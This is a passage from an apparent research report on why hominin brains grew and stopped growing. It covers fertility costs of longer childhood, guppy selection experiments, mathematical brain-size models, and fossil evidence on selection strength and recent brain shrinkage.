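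Suppose the extra year delays the first birth. If 1 percent of people die each year at that age, 1 percent fewer live to have children, and if 3 percent die, 3 percent fewer do. The lost reproductive time reduces births more. A woman who would have had children from 19 to 39 loses one year in twenty, or 5 percent, unless she has her children closer together or continues to a later age. With the lower death rate, she can expect 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.94 times as many children, a loss of 6 percent.

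Lengthening childhood reduces fertility more steeply with each added year, because each year of delay removes a larger share of the remaining years for having children. The tenth year of delay would reduce those years from eleven to ten and, with the same death rate, lower the expected number of children by another 10 percent. After ten years of delay, the woman could expect fewer than half as many children as with no delay. Help from grandparents and others can reduce this loss by allowing shorter gaps between births, but that help also takes food and time.

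### Breeding guppies for larger brains

These estimates matter only if selection can change brain size. Experiments with guppies leave little doubt that it can, at least in fish. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* describes the method. Researchers started three populations with 75 pairs each. They let each pair breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They founded one line with the offspring of parents that had the largest brains for their body length, and another with the offspring of those that had the smallest.

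*Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports that the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9 percent in relative brain size after two generations. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation they differed by 15.4 percent in relative brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons. Probably only about half of the difference in brain size came from increases in the large-brained lines, because relative brain size was decreasing in the small-brained lines.

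Half of 9 percent in two generations is still more than 2 percent per generation, which is very fast. Hominin brains grew by less than 0.001 percent per generation as they tripled in size over about 120,000 generations. Human breeding is nothing like selection in a fish laboratory, but the result makes a shortage of heritable variation an unlikely explanation for the halt.

*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) reports that large-brained females did better in a learning task, and defends the claim that bigger brains meant better learning against critics who doubted it. In a later test, females had to keep relearning which choice brought food. Brain size did not predict their learning strategies, so the benefit of a larger brain seems to depend on the task.

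The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Lower fertility directly reduces fitness, and it appeared even though the fish had regular meals. The experiment could not measure how much a better memory would benefit a guppy in a stream, where it has to find its own food and avoid predators.

### Whales, elephants and apes

A tight birth canal was probably not the only limit on intelligence, since animals with easier births have not surpassed us. Whales have no ring of pelvic bone for a newborn to pass through, and a newborn elephant is small relative to its mother. Both have brains several times heavier than ours, but neither has developed anything like human technology.

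Still, whales are weak comparisons for humans. An extra kilogram of brain may add far less ability in a whale than in a primate because of differences in body size and in how neurons are packed. An enormous mother can also support a large fetus more easily, so both the energy and birth limits differ. Extra cognition may also be less useful to a whale because it cannot make a fire or a spear, however clever it is.

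Great apes are a better comparison, since they have hands and primate neurons. Their births seem easier than ours, although Grunstra and colleagues note that the fit between the newborn's head and the mother's pelvis may be tighter than researchers used to think. Yet something other than birth kept their brains small, such as the food a larger brain would need, a longer childhood or a lack of uses for more intelligence.

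### Which limits were fixed

Only the fit between a particular head and a particular pelvis is a fixed limit. Across generations, the birth canal selected against larger newborn heads, and much more strongly as head size increased. It limited adult brain size less, because brains could grow more after birth. The ceiling on a mother's metabolism may be fixed during one pregnancy, but it can rise over many generations if there is enough food. Getting that food was a small burden in good years and a heavy one in bad years, and the burden of a longer childhood grew with each added year.

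Even if the extra growth takes place after birth, a brain 10 percent larger needs more food and more time. On the rough figures above, each of these needs would reduce the number of offspring by 6 percent in a population that was often short of food, leaving 0.94 × 0.94, or 88 percent. To make up for this, the larger brain would have had to raise the number of offspring by about 13 percent. In a well-fed population, where only the extra time would reduce the number, 6 percent would have been enough.

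These numbers depend on assumed death rates and energy budgets, and the true losses could easily be half or twice as large. Even so, they are consistent with intelligence having been very valuable. Among living people, a brain one standard deviation larger is associated with only about 3.6 more IQ points. If a larger brain gave our ancestors no more benefit than that, each point could have increased offspring by over 3 percent in a hungry population without making up for the losses from a larger brain.

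## Models that predict brain size from energy costs and foraging problems

The rough figures for food and childhood cover each burden of a larger brain separately and do not estimate its benefit. Several mathematical models combine the burdens with an assumed benefit to calculate how large a brain should become. The most detailed, known as the brain model, predicts adult brain and body size in kilograms. The evolutionary biologist Mauricio González-Forero and his colleagues published it in 2017 and later extended it.

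### One female's energy from birth to menopause

*A model for brain life history evolution* follows a female from birth until she stops reproducing. It leaves out males, and daughters are clones of their mothers except for rare mutations. At each age, the calculation goes through the same steps:

1. Her body mass and her success at getting food determine how much energy her body uses at rest.
2. Part of this energy goes to the upkeep of the tissues she already has.
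3. She divides the rest between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the remainder of her body.
4. Her brain uses half of its own energy to learn and remember skills for getting food.
5. Her new level of skill determines her success at getting food at the next age.

Her genes control how energy is divided in step 3, and the division can change with age. "Reproductive tissue" here means only the ovarian follicles that are almost ready to release an egg. Births are proportional to the mass of these follicles, so fitness is follicle mass added up over her life, with each age weighted by her chance of surviving to it. A computer searches for the division of energy that no mutant could improve on. The ages at which the brain stops growing and reproduction begins result from this search and are not set in advance.

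Each tissue grows at the rate

growth in kilograms = share × (resting energy − upkeep) / energy needed to build a kilogram

The upkeep figures come from measurements. Each kilogram of brain tissue needs 313 megajoules a year, and each kilogram of the rest of the body needs 30. A 1.3-kilogram brain therefore uses 1.3 × 313 = 407 megajoules a year, or about 266 kilocalories a day. The other 48.7 kilograms of a 50-kilogram woman use about 957 kilocalories a day. The brain's share of the total is 22 percent, close to the usual figure of 20 percent.

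The model measures skill in terabytes. Learning a terabyte takes 250 megajoules, and remembering it takes 50 megajoules a year. The adult brain uses 407 megajoules a year, and half of that, about 203, is available for skills. A woman with 2 terabytes of skill uses 100 megajoules a year to remember them, leaving enough to learn about 0.4 terabytes more. At about 4 terabytes, memory takes all the available energy and learning stops. The terabyte is only a rough unit here because it depends on the energy needed for memory, which the modellers chose from a range estimated for cells in the rat cerebellum.

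In the model, adult skill is proportional to brain mass, so the cognitive return on brain tissue never diminishes. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles consider this one of the model's more general results, since it follows from a few assumptions about where the brain's energy goes. But it also requires a terabyte of skill to use the same amount of energy in a large brain as in a small one. That is false if longer wiring makes large brains less efficient, as Laughlin thinks. The model cannot test his explanation because it leaves out wiring.

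### Strongly and weakly diminishing returns of learning

Skill increases the share of the available food energy that a forager manages to obtain. This share is

success = c / (c + α)

Here α (alpha) is the difficulty of foraging, and c is the forager's competence, which depends on her skill, x. The model treats competence as either an exponential function of skill, exp(γx), or a power function, x^γ. In both, γ (gamma) now measures how effective skills are.

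The next table shows how success rises with learning in each version. Both columns use the exponential version's human settings, α = 1.15 and γ = 0.6. The published power version has its own settings, so the last column only illustrates the shape of the curve. Skill at birth is 0 in the exponential version and 1 in the power version.

| Skill gained since birth (terabytes) | Success, exponential | Success, power |
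|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The returns to learning diminish weakly in the exponential column and strongly in the power column. The fourth terabyte adds nearly half as much success as the first in the exponential version, but just over a quarter as much in the power version.

Human-sized brains evolve only when the food returns from additional skills diminish weakly. A growing girl has to feed a large brain for years before she has any children. If the first few skills bring in most of the food she will ever get, she does better to stop growing her brain and reproduce earlier. If later skills still bring in substantially more food, that food can make up for the energy her larger brain used while she was growing.

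Foraging also has to be fairly difficult. If α were 0.1, a newborn with no skills would succeed 91 percent of the time even without her mother's help, so she would gain little from learning. If α were 100, a woman with 4 terabytes of skill would succeed only 10 percent of the time and would not get enough food to support a large brain. The original model predicts large brains when foraging is moderately difficult and skills are moderately effective.

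The model also favours larger brains when memory uses more energy, because a given skill then requires more brain tissue. If remembering a terabyte took half as much energy, a brain of 0.65 kilograms could hold the same 4 terabytes. Foraging success is already close to its maximum at that level, so using the saved energy to hold more skill would bring little extra food. The model is therefore consistent with Yudkowsky's suggestion that a more efficient brain might have become a smaller one.

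### When another 100 grams no longer pays

The same settings allow a rough comparison of the energy that extra brain tissue brings in and the energy it uses. Suppose a woman forages alone and would have 1,400 kilocalories a day of resting energy if she always succeeded.

| Brain (kg) | Success | Gain from another 100 g (kcal a day) | Upkeep of another 100 g (kcal a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 47 | 20 |
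| 1.0 | 0.85 | 31 | 20 |
| 1.3 | 0.91 | 20 | 20 |
| 2.0 | 0.97 | 6 | 20 |

The balance at 1.3 kilograms is not independent evidence that the model is right, because 1,400 is a round number and the modellers had already adjusted the learning settings to fit human growth. The table also leaves out the energy and time needed to grow the tissue. Still, it shows the kind of explanation the model offers, in which each added gram needs the same upkeep but brings a smaller gain. This is the flattening benefit from the earlier three-case example.

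The gain has to shrink, because nobody can succeed more than 100 percent of the time. A woman who already gets 91 percent of the available energy can get at most 10 percent more. She is like Yudkowsky's forager who can already outwit any deer. But the model leaves out the possibility that skill could increase the amount of food available, for example through a new kind of trap or a way of making a poisonous plant edible. The model therefore assumes that the fitness return on cognition eventually diminishes, so it cannot be evidence that the return actually diminished.

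The comparison between the two learning curves is more informative. It suggests that, if the rest of the model is roughly right, strongly diminishing returns would have stopped the brain from growing well before it reached its present size. This is a more exact version of Yudkowsky's inference that brain growth counts against sharply diminishing returns. Like his inference, it applies only to returns up to the human level.

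### Foraging alone, together or against others

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, added other people to the model. A female faces four types of problem in getting energy: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, and with a partner against another pair. The researchers varied the proportions of these problems to find the mix that predicted brain and body sizes closest to those of an adult woman.

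The best mix was 60 percent working alone against nature, 30 percent cooperating against nature and 10 percent competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. It produced a brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with an observed average of 1.31.

With weakly diminishing returns, a population that faces only foraging problems evolves brains as large as a Neanderthal's, about 1.44 kilograms. Cooperation makes them smaller, because someone who can rely on a partner's skill has less reason to support a large brain of her own. In the best-fitting mix, social problems bring the brain down to human size, so these percentages do not mean that foraging alone caused 60 percent of the brain's growth.

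Competition between individuals often fails to start an arms race in brain size. McElreath (2018) explains why in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary on the study. Rivals become harder to beat as they too become cleverer, whereas fruit gets no harder to find, so greater skill may bring in little extra energy when individuals compete. When competition is common, the simulated population can cycle between larger and smaller brains, or abandon brain growth and reproduce early. With weakly diminishing returns, competition between individuals can produce larger brains, but in smaller bodies than those of modern humans.

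This result counts against the idea that human brains grew mainly because people gained from being cleverer than one another, as in Friedman's comparison with giraffes, but only for competition over food. The model does not include competition for mates, so it cannot rule out the runaway sexual selection that Yudkowsky considered.

Foraging may also be prominent partly because of how the modellers chose their settings. They adjusted several uncertain settings until the model fitted human growth with only individual foraging problems, then kept those values while varying the mix of problems. Settings adjusted under mostly cooperative conditions might favour a different mix. McElreath praises the approach for producing exact predictions that can fail, but warns that some predicted sizes are sensitive to details such as how skill translates into reproductive success. He also calls for more measurements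 of how skills increase with age, because few exist.

### A larger brain without direct selection

Early versions of the brain model assumed that evolution had reached equilibrium and calculated only that end point. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) also calculated the path towards it. In this model, a mutation slightly changes the effort put into growing one tissue at one age. The effort for each tissue at each age is a separate trait, so three tissues and 470 age steps of a tenth of a year give 1,410 traits. The model calculates how each change affects the rest of a female's development and how many offspring she has.

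The simulation starts with females about the size of australopithecines. When it switches from the conditions that fit australopithecines to those that fit modern humans, the adult brain immediately grows to about 0.6 kilograms without any genetic change, because the food supply is different. Evolution then increases the brain to about 1.3 kilograms.

Throughout this growth, selection never acts directly on brain size. *Direct selection* on a trait is the change in fitness from changing that trait alone. In the model, the chance of survival is constant and births depend only on follicles, so if a woman's brain became larger while her follicles stayed the same, she would have the same number of children.

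Brains grow because the genes that enlarge them also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life. A girl who puts energy into her brain has fewer follicles when young, but she becomes a better forager and can support more of them as an adult. The change in average brain size is proportional to a sum over all ages:

sum of (genetic covariance of brain size with follicles at that age × direct selection on follicles at that age)

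The covariance between brain size and follicle count is positive if genes that increase one also tend to increase the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two ages. Brain size has a covariance of −0.2 with early follicles and +0.5 with late ones, and direct selection is 1.0 on early follicles and 0.6 on late ones. Multiplying each covariance by the selection at that age and adding the results gives −0.2 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.1, so brains grow even though selection on late follicles is weaker. If the covariance with late follicles were only +0.2, the sum would be −0.08 and brains would shrink.

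Difficult foraging and weakly diminishing returns make the late covariance large enough for brains to grow. González-Forero concludes that ecology, and possibly culture, enlarged the brain in the model by changing how bodies develop, while selection still acted directly only on follicles. He and Gómez-Robles call the brain a *spandrel*, a term the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used for a by-product of selection for something else.

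### What "the fitness value of a bigger brain" can mean

A bigger brain could still have been valuable to our ancestors, because "fitness value" can refer either to direct selection or to *total selection*, which includes everything that a change in the trait leads to later in life. A delivery van has no direct effect on a shop's income, because customers pay only for the goods, but the shop may earn much more with one. In the brain model, a larger brain similarly affects fitness only through food and follicles.

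In this report, marginal benefit and marginal cost refer to total effects. Total selection in the model favours larger brains at first and becomes slightly negative as brains reach human size. Direct selection is absent because the model lets the brain affect fitness only through energy, so its absence doesn't show that intelligence had little value. If intelligence also helped people avoid predators, for example, direct selection on it would no longer be zero.

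The opposite result can depend just as much on assumptions. González-Forero contrasts his work with Mark Grabowski's *Bigger brains led to bigger bodies?* (2016), which concluded that direct selection on brain size must have driven its growth. That study assumed that selection on traits other than brain and body size could be ignored. Neither analysis used data to test whether selection acted on brains or on follicles.

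González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite some genetic evidence for a connection between brains and fertility. Genes associated with skull shape are more active in the female reproductive system, and many genes are active in both the brain and the testes. This overlap makes it plausible that some genes affect both brains and fertility, but it does not establish the pattern the model requires, in which genes for larger brains reduce fertility early in life and raise it later.

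In the simpler models, selection acts directly on brain size and stops when a slightly larger or smaller brain would bring no net gain. In the 2024 version, genes control the effort that goes into growth, and evolution stops when no change in that effort would raise fitness. Slightly smaller brains would still be better on balance, but no available mutation produces them without other effects that cancel the gain. A stable brain size therefore need not mean that a little more brain had a net value of exactly zero. The difference is slight in the model, and nobody knows how large it was in real populations.

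### What the brain model recovers and misses

The brain model, given different mixes of problems and the right learning curve, predicts adult brain and body sizes close to those of six *Homo* species and less close to those of *Australopithecus afarensis*. It also produces a long childhood followed by adolescence, and the optimisation version gets the timing mostly right. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles find that larger-brained species take longer to reach adult brain size. In the model, *Homo habilis* reaches it at 2 or 3 years, *Homo erectus* at 7 or 8, and Neanderthals and modern humans after 12.

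The model is also consistent with archaeological evidence about culture. It fits the fossils only if the returns of learning diminish strongly for *Homo erectus* and earlier species, and weakly for *Homo heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals and modern humans. This change may represent cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it inherits, because people can benefit from learning for longer if earlier generations have left them more to learn. Complex stone tools and control of fire suggest that cumulative culture developed at around the same time. But the link with culture is an interpretation, because the model doesn't include teachers, tools or inherited knowledge, only a change in how strongly the returns of learning diminish.

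The model fails mostly in the paths between the end points. Simulated *Homo habilis* brains swing between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before they settle, and those of *Homo ergaster*, an early African relative of *Homo erectus*, also rise and fall unrealistically. Neanderthal brains reach their final size much too early. The path to modern humans includes a recent decline in brain size, which the fossils also show, but the simulated decline is only about 20 grams and comes too soon. The model never produces the very large brains of Pleistocene *Homo sapiens*. Simulated children's brains grow in spurts that do not appear in averaged data from real children.

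The outcome also depends on the starting point. If the ancestors have small bodies, the conditions that otherwise lead to human-sized brains can make the brain disappear, leaving females that reproduce briefly when young and then shrink. This loss of the brain does not happen when they face only individual foraging problems. It does not describe real hominins, but it shows that the same costs and benefits can have more than one stable result.

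The successes are less impressive because the modellers had so much freedom to adjust the model. Twelve settings come from data, including the energy costs and the death rate. The modellers adjusted seven others by hand to improve the fit to human growth, although data limited the choice for two of them. They then searched for the best-fitting mix of problems separately for each species. For each one, they had only two numbers to match, adult brain size and adult body size, but could vary three independent proportions, the learning curve and the way partners combine their skills.

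This freedom has limits, since no mix of problems produced human-sized brains when returns diminished strongly. A fairer test would compare many versions of the model, and its rivals, with all the growth and fossil data at once. This was impractical until recently because a single run took about three days. The 2024 version takes about four minutes, so 100,000 runs would take nine months instead of more than 800 years. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose such a comparison, but their review tests only one version, and only qualitatively.

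### Brains and long lives as joint investments

The brain model keeps the death rate constant, so a cleverer forager does not live longer. In *The emergence of humans* (2002), the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and the economist Arthur Robson instead treated a large brain and a long life as investments that evolve together.

Their model builds on what *Foraging and the importance of knowledge in Pemba, Tanzania* calls embodied capital theory. According to this theory, people spend a long childhood building the bodies and skills they need to obtain rich but hard-to-get foods. As adults, they use these foods to support larger families and reduce their risk of dying.

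A simple example shows why investing in a larger brain and investing in survival each make the other more worthwhile. Suppose a larger brain uses 40 extra units of food in childhood and brings in 1 extra unit in every adult year. If 4 percent of adults die each year at every age, a young adult can expect about 25 more years, so the larger brain brings in less extra food than it used. If only 2 percent die, she can expect about 50 years, and it brings in more. A more productive adult also has more future food to lose by dying, so she gains more from spending energy on staying alive.

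The theory predicts that large brains, long childhoods and long lives should occur together. Humans fit this pattern, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that other large-brained animals, such as elephants, toothed whales and capuchin monkeys, share parts of it. But body size, diet and safety from predators may affect both brain size and lifespan, so a correlation between the two is weak evidence for the theory.

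Children also depend on others for food during a long childhood. According to *Inclusive fitness and differential productivity across the life course determine intergenerational transfers*, the models of Kaplan and Robson let individuals borrow food when young and repay it when older, without penalty. In reality, adults give food mainly to relatives, and some children have no surviving grandparents or skilled uncles. If such help is unreliable, a long childhood reduces fitness more than the models assume, and the best brain size is probably smaller than they predict.

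Davison and Gurven (2022), in *The importance of elders*, calculate how strongly selection acts at each age when families pool their energy. They find that when older people share food and information, selection can favour survival well beyond the last birth. A skill learned in childhood may therefore bring returns for decades after a woman's own fertility ends, but the brain model omits any returns after menopause.

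### Brains as storage for culture

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* treats the brain as a store of useful knowledge and explains its growth by how much there is to learn. People in the model can work things out for themselves or learn them from others. When others know more, a larger brain has more to store, and larger brains in turn let the population keep more knowledge.

How far this loop goes depends partly on how well people copy one another. In a much simpler calculation than the published model, suppose that each generation retains a share r of what the last one knew and discovers 10 new units. Knowledge then settles at

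10 / (1 − r)

The amount of knowledge settles at 20 units if r is 0.5 and at 100 if r is 0.9. Better copying alone makes five times as much knowledge available, so the second population may benefit from larger brains than the first could use.

The published model predicts that large brains occur with social learning, large groups and long childhoods, and that brain size increases rapidly only under a narrow set of conditions. This could explain why so few lineages evolved the way humans did. Because the model predicts a pattern rather than a brain size in kilograms, it is harder to contradict with a measurement.

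*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* uses a computer model to make a similar case. It argues that almost any culturally transmitted skill could drive the process if the skill is mentally demanding, hard to learn without accurate copying and useful for reproduction. This idea is so broad that it is compatible with most other explanations of brain growth and difficult to test against them.

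Robin Dunbar and Susanne Shultz doubt both the cultural and the foraging accounts. They favour the social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates need large brains to live in large, closely bonded groups. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017), they object to the cultural account because stone tools stayed much the same for very long periods and do not track the growth of hominin skulls well. They also argue that foraging accounts do not explain why brain size correlates with group size in primates. In their view, predators may matter more to an animal's fitness than food does.

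They know of only one study that directly measured whether better decisions about food raise fitness. It followed six female baboons and found that those that chose a better diet as yearlings lived longer and had more offspring. The sample is very small, and a good diet at that age may partly reflect a capable mother or good health. Even so, the study comes closer to measuring fitness returns than the brain model does, because the model assumes the link between skill and reproduction.

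González-Forero and Gardner's brain model is a poor test of the social brain hypothesis because it leaves out predators and the work of keeping a group together. Its social problems all involve getting energy from nature or from rivals. They showed that those problems need not enlarge the brain, but the demands of living in a group for protection from predators still could.

### Whether the models need a fixed limit

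The three main models differ in how a larger brain benefits its owner, as the next table shows.

| Model | Benefit of a larger brain | Cost of a larger brain | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain model | More food from greater skill | Energy for growth and upkeep, later reproduction | Adult brain and body size in kilograms |
| Kaplan and Robson | More food over a longer adult life | Food and time during childhood | Large brains go with long lives |
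| *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* | Room for more useful knowledge | Lower fitness as the brain grows | Large brains go with social learning and large groups |

None of these models requires a maximum brain size. In the brain model, growth ends even though no limit on skull size, pelvis size or energy prevents a larger brain. González-Forero attributes the end of growth to "constraint", by which he means that no available way of dividing energy over a lifetime would produce more follicles. This trade-off would change if food became easier to get or brain tissue needed less energy.

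The model's closest equivalent to the birth canal is the newborn's brain size, which is fixed at the modern human value for every species. Adult brains still differ between the simulated species by hundreds of grams because they grow by different amounts after birth. This agrees with the anatomical evidence that the birth canal restricts the adult brain much less than the newborn's.

So a fixed limit on brain size is not necessary to explain why human brains stopped near 1.3 kilograms. Such a limit may still have existed, since a model that leaves out the pelvis cannot show that the pelvis had no effect. The models also don't show whether the gains from intelligence had become small. The brain model matches human brains using a benefit that flattens because a forager can never get more than all the available food. If skill could also increase the amount of food available, the benefit might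 flatten much later, and something else, such as a more steeply rising cost, would have to stop the brain at the same size.

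## What fossils show about the pace and the halt of brain growth

Only fossil skulls can show how fast brains grew during human evolution and when they stopped growing, even if a model predicts the right final size. Researchers can also use the breeder's equation to estimate from the rate of growth how strongly selection favoured larger brains.

### How weak the average selection was

Hominin brains tripled in about 3.5 million years, which is 140,000 generations of 25 years. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10 percent of the average, so it grows along with the brain, from about 45 cubic centimetres among australopithecines to 135 among living people. Logarithms allow for this:

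growth in standard deviations = ln(3) / 0.10 = 11

growth per generation = 11 / 140,000 = 0.00008

selection gradient = 0.00008 / 0.5 = 0.00016

The last line assumes a heritability of 0.5. On that assumption, hominins with brains one standard deviation larger than their neighbours' had on average 0.016 percent more offspring, or about one extra child for every 6,000.

A larger set of fossils gives nearly the same result. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 233 skulls from 14 earlier studies. The best-fitting line through their brain sizes rises 13.3 standard deviations in 127,600 generations, which implies a gradient of 0.02 percent.

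Selection on intelligence need not have been much stronger. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen thought the true correlation between brain size and intelligence might be as high as 0.3, and concluded that selection on intelligence, at the strength then estimated, was enough to explain how fast the brain grew. If the genetic correlation is instead 0.24, like the correlation among living people, and selection acted on intelligence alone, then people one standard deviation more intelligent than average needed only about 0.07 percent more offspring to produce that growth.

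Selection this weak might seem no different from chance. A population's average also drifts at random, because some people happen to have more surviving children than others. After t generations with N breeding adults, the typical drift in standard deviations is

√(h² × t / N)

In a population of 10,000 breeding adults, with a heritability of 0.5, random drift would typically shift average brain size by 0.22 standard deviations in 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years. Selection at its average strength would shift it by only 0.08, so drift could easily have outweighed selection over periods of that length. Over 140,000 generations, drift would typically shift the average by 2.6 standard deviations, but the fossils show a rise of 11, so drift is a poor explanation of the whole increase.

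### Strong selection spread over a million years

Grabowski (2016), in *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?*, describes the selection that enlarged the brain as strong. He uses a formula that Russell Lande published in 1979, which extends the breeder's equation to several traits at once:

β = G⁻¹ × Δz

Here Δz is the change in average brain mass and average body mass. G measures how much heritable variation each trait has and how much of it they share. Some genes affect both brain and body, so selection for larger brains can also enlarge bodies. Multiplying Δz by the inverse of G removes these side effects and gives β, the direct selection on each trait.

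Between *Australopithecus afarensis* and early *Homo erectus*, average brain mass rose from 462 to 775 grams and average body mass from 39 to 51 kilograms. Grabowski finds that selection for larger brains may have produced both increases without selection for larger bodies. Lande suggested that a looser genetic link between brain size and body size allowed primates to evolve unusually large brains. Grabowski found no sign that this link is looser in humans than in chimpanzees, so a further loosening probably does not explain why human brains grew so much more.

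The strong selection he reports is compatible with the tiny gradient above because he applies Lande's formula to each transition as a whole. An increase from 462 to 775 grams is 5.2 standard deviations, but the two species lived roughly 1.65 million years, or 66,000 generations, apart. The average gradient per generation was therefore again about 0.016 percent.

### A brain that follows a moving optimum

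A gradient so close to zero is what one would expect if the best brain size rose slowly and the average brain followed close behind. Suppose a brain that is d standard deviations from the best size lowers fitness by kd²/2, so that k measures how much a wrong size matters. The gradient is then k × d. If the best size rises by v standard deviations per generation, the population keeps up when

lag = v / (h² × k)

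The next table uses the average speed of hominin brain growth for v and gives the lag for a brain of 1.3 litres.

| Fitness lost one standard deviation from the best size | Lag behind the best size (cm³) | Selection gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 4 | 0.016% |
| 2.5% | 0.4 | 0.016% |
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.016% |

The gradient is the same in every row, so skulls can show how fast the best brain size changed but not how much having a brain of that size mattered.

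We can infer even less from the fossils about the gross benefit. On the earlier rough figures for a hungry population, a brain 10 percent larger had to raise the number of offspring by 13 percent to make up for the extra food and the longer childhood. If so, a gross benefit of about 13.016 percent would have been enough to keep brains growing at the observed rate. If the losses had been 1 percent, a benefit of about 1.016 percent would have been enough. A steady trend in skulls is compatible with either case, and also with large, offsetting changes in benefits and losses. This is another problem for Yudkowsky's reading of the trend.

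### Bursts, pauses and reversals

The long-term average of 0.016 percent also doesn't show how selection varied. The average would be the same if selection acted in only one generation in a hundred, with a gradient of 1.6 percent, or if selection favoured larger brains by 1.6 percent in 50.5 percent of generations and smaller brains by 1.6 percent in the rest.

In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) conclude that short episodes of selection for larger brains probably alternated with periods of stability or random drift. Hominin brain size as a whole seems to rise gradually, but the episodes were too short for the fossil record to show them separately.

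The fossils may show longer pauses in brain growth. Gingerich groups the skulls into periods of 100,000 years and finds little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, little change until 0.7 million, and then growth almost to the end of the Pleistocene. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution*, a study of 193 fossils, also finds only very slow growth until about two million years ago. However, Gingerich's phases depend on the length of the periods. He can't distinguish the two phases of growth from random change when he uses periods of 50,000 years, or the two pauses when he uses periods of 200,000 years.

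Püschel and colleagues found gradual brain growth within species and see fewer pauses. They analysed 285 skulls, repeating each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible dates, body sizes and family trees. The upward trend was steepest in Neanderthals. The number of times a lineage had split into new species did not predict its brain size. They reject both the idea of one weak, constant pressure throughout hominin evolution and that of brief jumps separated by long periods without change.

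Tattersall disagrees, arguing that brain size stayed the same too often for growth within species to be the main explanation. Part of this dispute is about how to sort fossils into species. When researchers divide the same skulls among more species, some of the growth that would have counted as change within a species counts instead as a difference between species. Du and colleagues estimate that change within lineages accounts for 88 percent of the trend if there were few species and 64 percent if there were many.

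The speed of change during a burst is even harder to estimate. Gingerich estimates that average brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, over a thousand times the long-term rate, with increases and decreases mostly cancelling out. This is probably much too high, because his 233 skulls come from 98 different dates. Each average therefore rests on two or three individuals, and two groups that small from the same population would often differ by half a standard deviation or more. When he groups and smooths the data, the estimate falls to 0.003 standard deviations per generation. That would still require a gradient of 0.6 percent, nearly 40 times the long-term average.

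### When growth stopped

*Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution* (Hawks, 2011) reports that average brain volume was close to 1,500 cubic centimetres by about 30,000 years ago. Average volume had risen by about 70 cubic centimetres every 100,000 years during most of the previous 800,000 years.

At that speed, 30,000 more years of growth would have added 21 cubic centimetres. The average for Pleistocene *Homo sapiens* comes from only 29 skulls, so it could easily be wrong by 25 cubic centimetres. If later skulls had also averaged 1,500 cubic centimetres, nobody could tell from fossils whether growth had stopped or continued at its usual pace. The main evidence that growth ended is that later skulls are smaller.

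A halt may also be temporary. If Gingerich's phases are right, brain size changed little for 800,000 years and then began to rise again. Whatever held brain size steady during that pause either wasn't a fixed limit or was one that selection later moved. The present halt has lasted less than a twentieth as long as that pause.

A stable brain size also does not prove that selection had stopped. In Grabowski's data, average brain mass was 1,287 grams in *Homo heidelbergensis* (about 600,000 to 100,000 years ago) and 1,299 grams in modern humans, while average body mass fell from 71 to 58 kilograms. Hawks estimates that, because brain and body size share genes, selection for smaller bodies reduces brain volume by 4.3 cubic centimetres for each kilogram of body mass lost. If selection favoured smaller bodies for their own sake, brains should have shrunk by about 55 cubic centimetres. Selection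 for larger brains may have cancelled that loss, and Grabowski does find selection in that direction.

Other lineages show that brains can shrink or stay small. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, the southern African species *Homo naledi* had a brain of only 465 to 610 cubic centimetres, although it lived at the same time as Neanderthals. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* (Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues, 2010) reconstructed brain sizes for 60 living and extinct primates. Brains generally became larger, but both absolute brain size and size relative to the body fell along several branches of the family tree.

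### Did brains shrink after the ice age?

Hawks reports that brain volume fell by 100 to 150 cubic centimetres in Europe, China, southern Africa and Australia during the last 10,000 years. The decline is about one standard deviation, and it was at least 14 times as fast as the earlier growth. Europe has the most detailed record. The table gives the averages for men that Hawks takes from a compilation by Maciej Henneberg.

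| Period in Europe | Average volume, men (cm³) |
|---|---|
| Mesolithic, the last foragers | 1,567 |
| Neolithic and Copper Age, the first farmers | 1,496 |
| Bronze and Iron Ages | 1,468 |
| Roman period | 1,452 |
| Early Middle Ages | 1,449 |
| Late Middle Ages | 1,418 |
| Modern times | 1,391 |

Smaller bodies don't explain the fall. Average body mass declined by less than 5 kilograms, which would reduce brain volume by about 22 cubic centimetres. Body mass would have had to decline by about 34 kilograms to reduce brain volume by 150 cubic centimetres. European men's average height also stayed roughly constant over the last 4,000 to 6,000 years, while their average brain volume fell by 105 cubic centimetres.

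Researchers disagree about when the decline happened and whether it happened at all. The anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and his colleagues used a large database of skulls to date it to only 3,000 years ago, according to the podcast page *Why did our brains shrink 3000 years ago?* (Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute, 2022). The European averages don't settle the date. Average volume fell by 99 cubic centimetres from the Mesolithic to the Bronze and Iron Ages, and it has fallen by 77 since. But the Mesolithic average comes from only 35 skulls. If the comparison starts with the first farmers, whose average comes from 1,017 skulls, nearly three-quarters of the fall came after the Bronze and Iron Ages.

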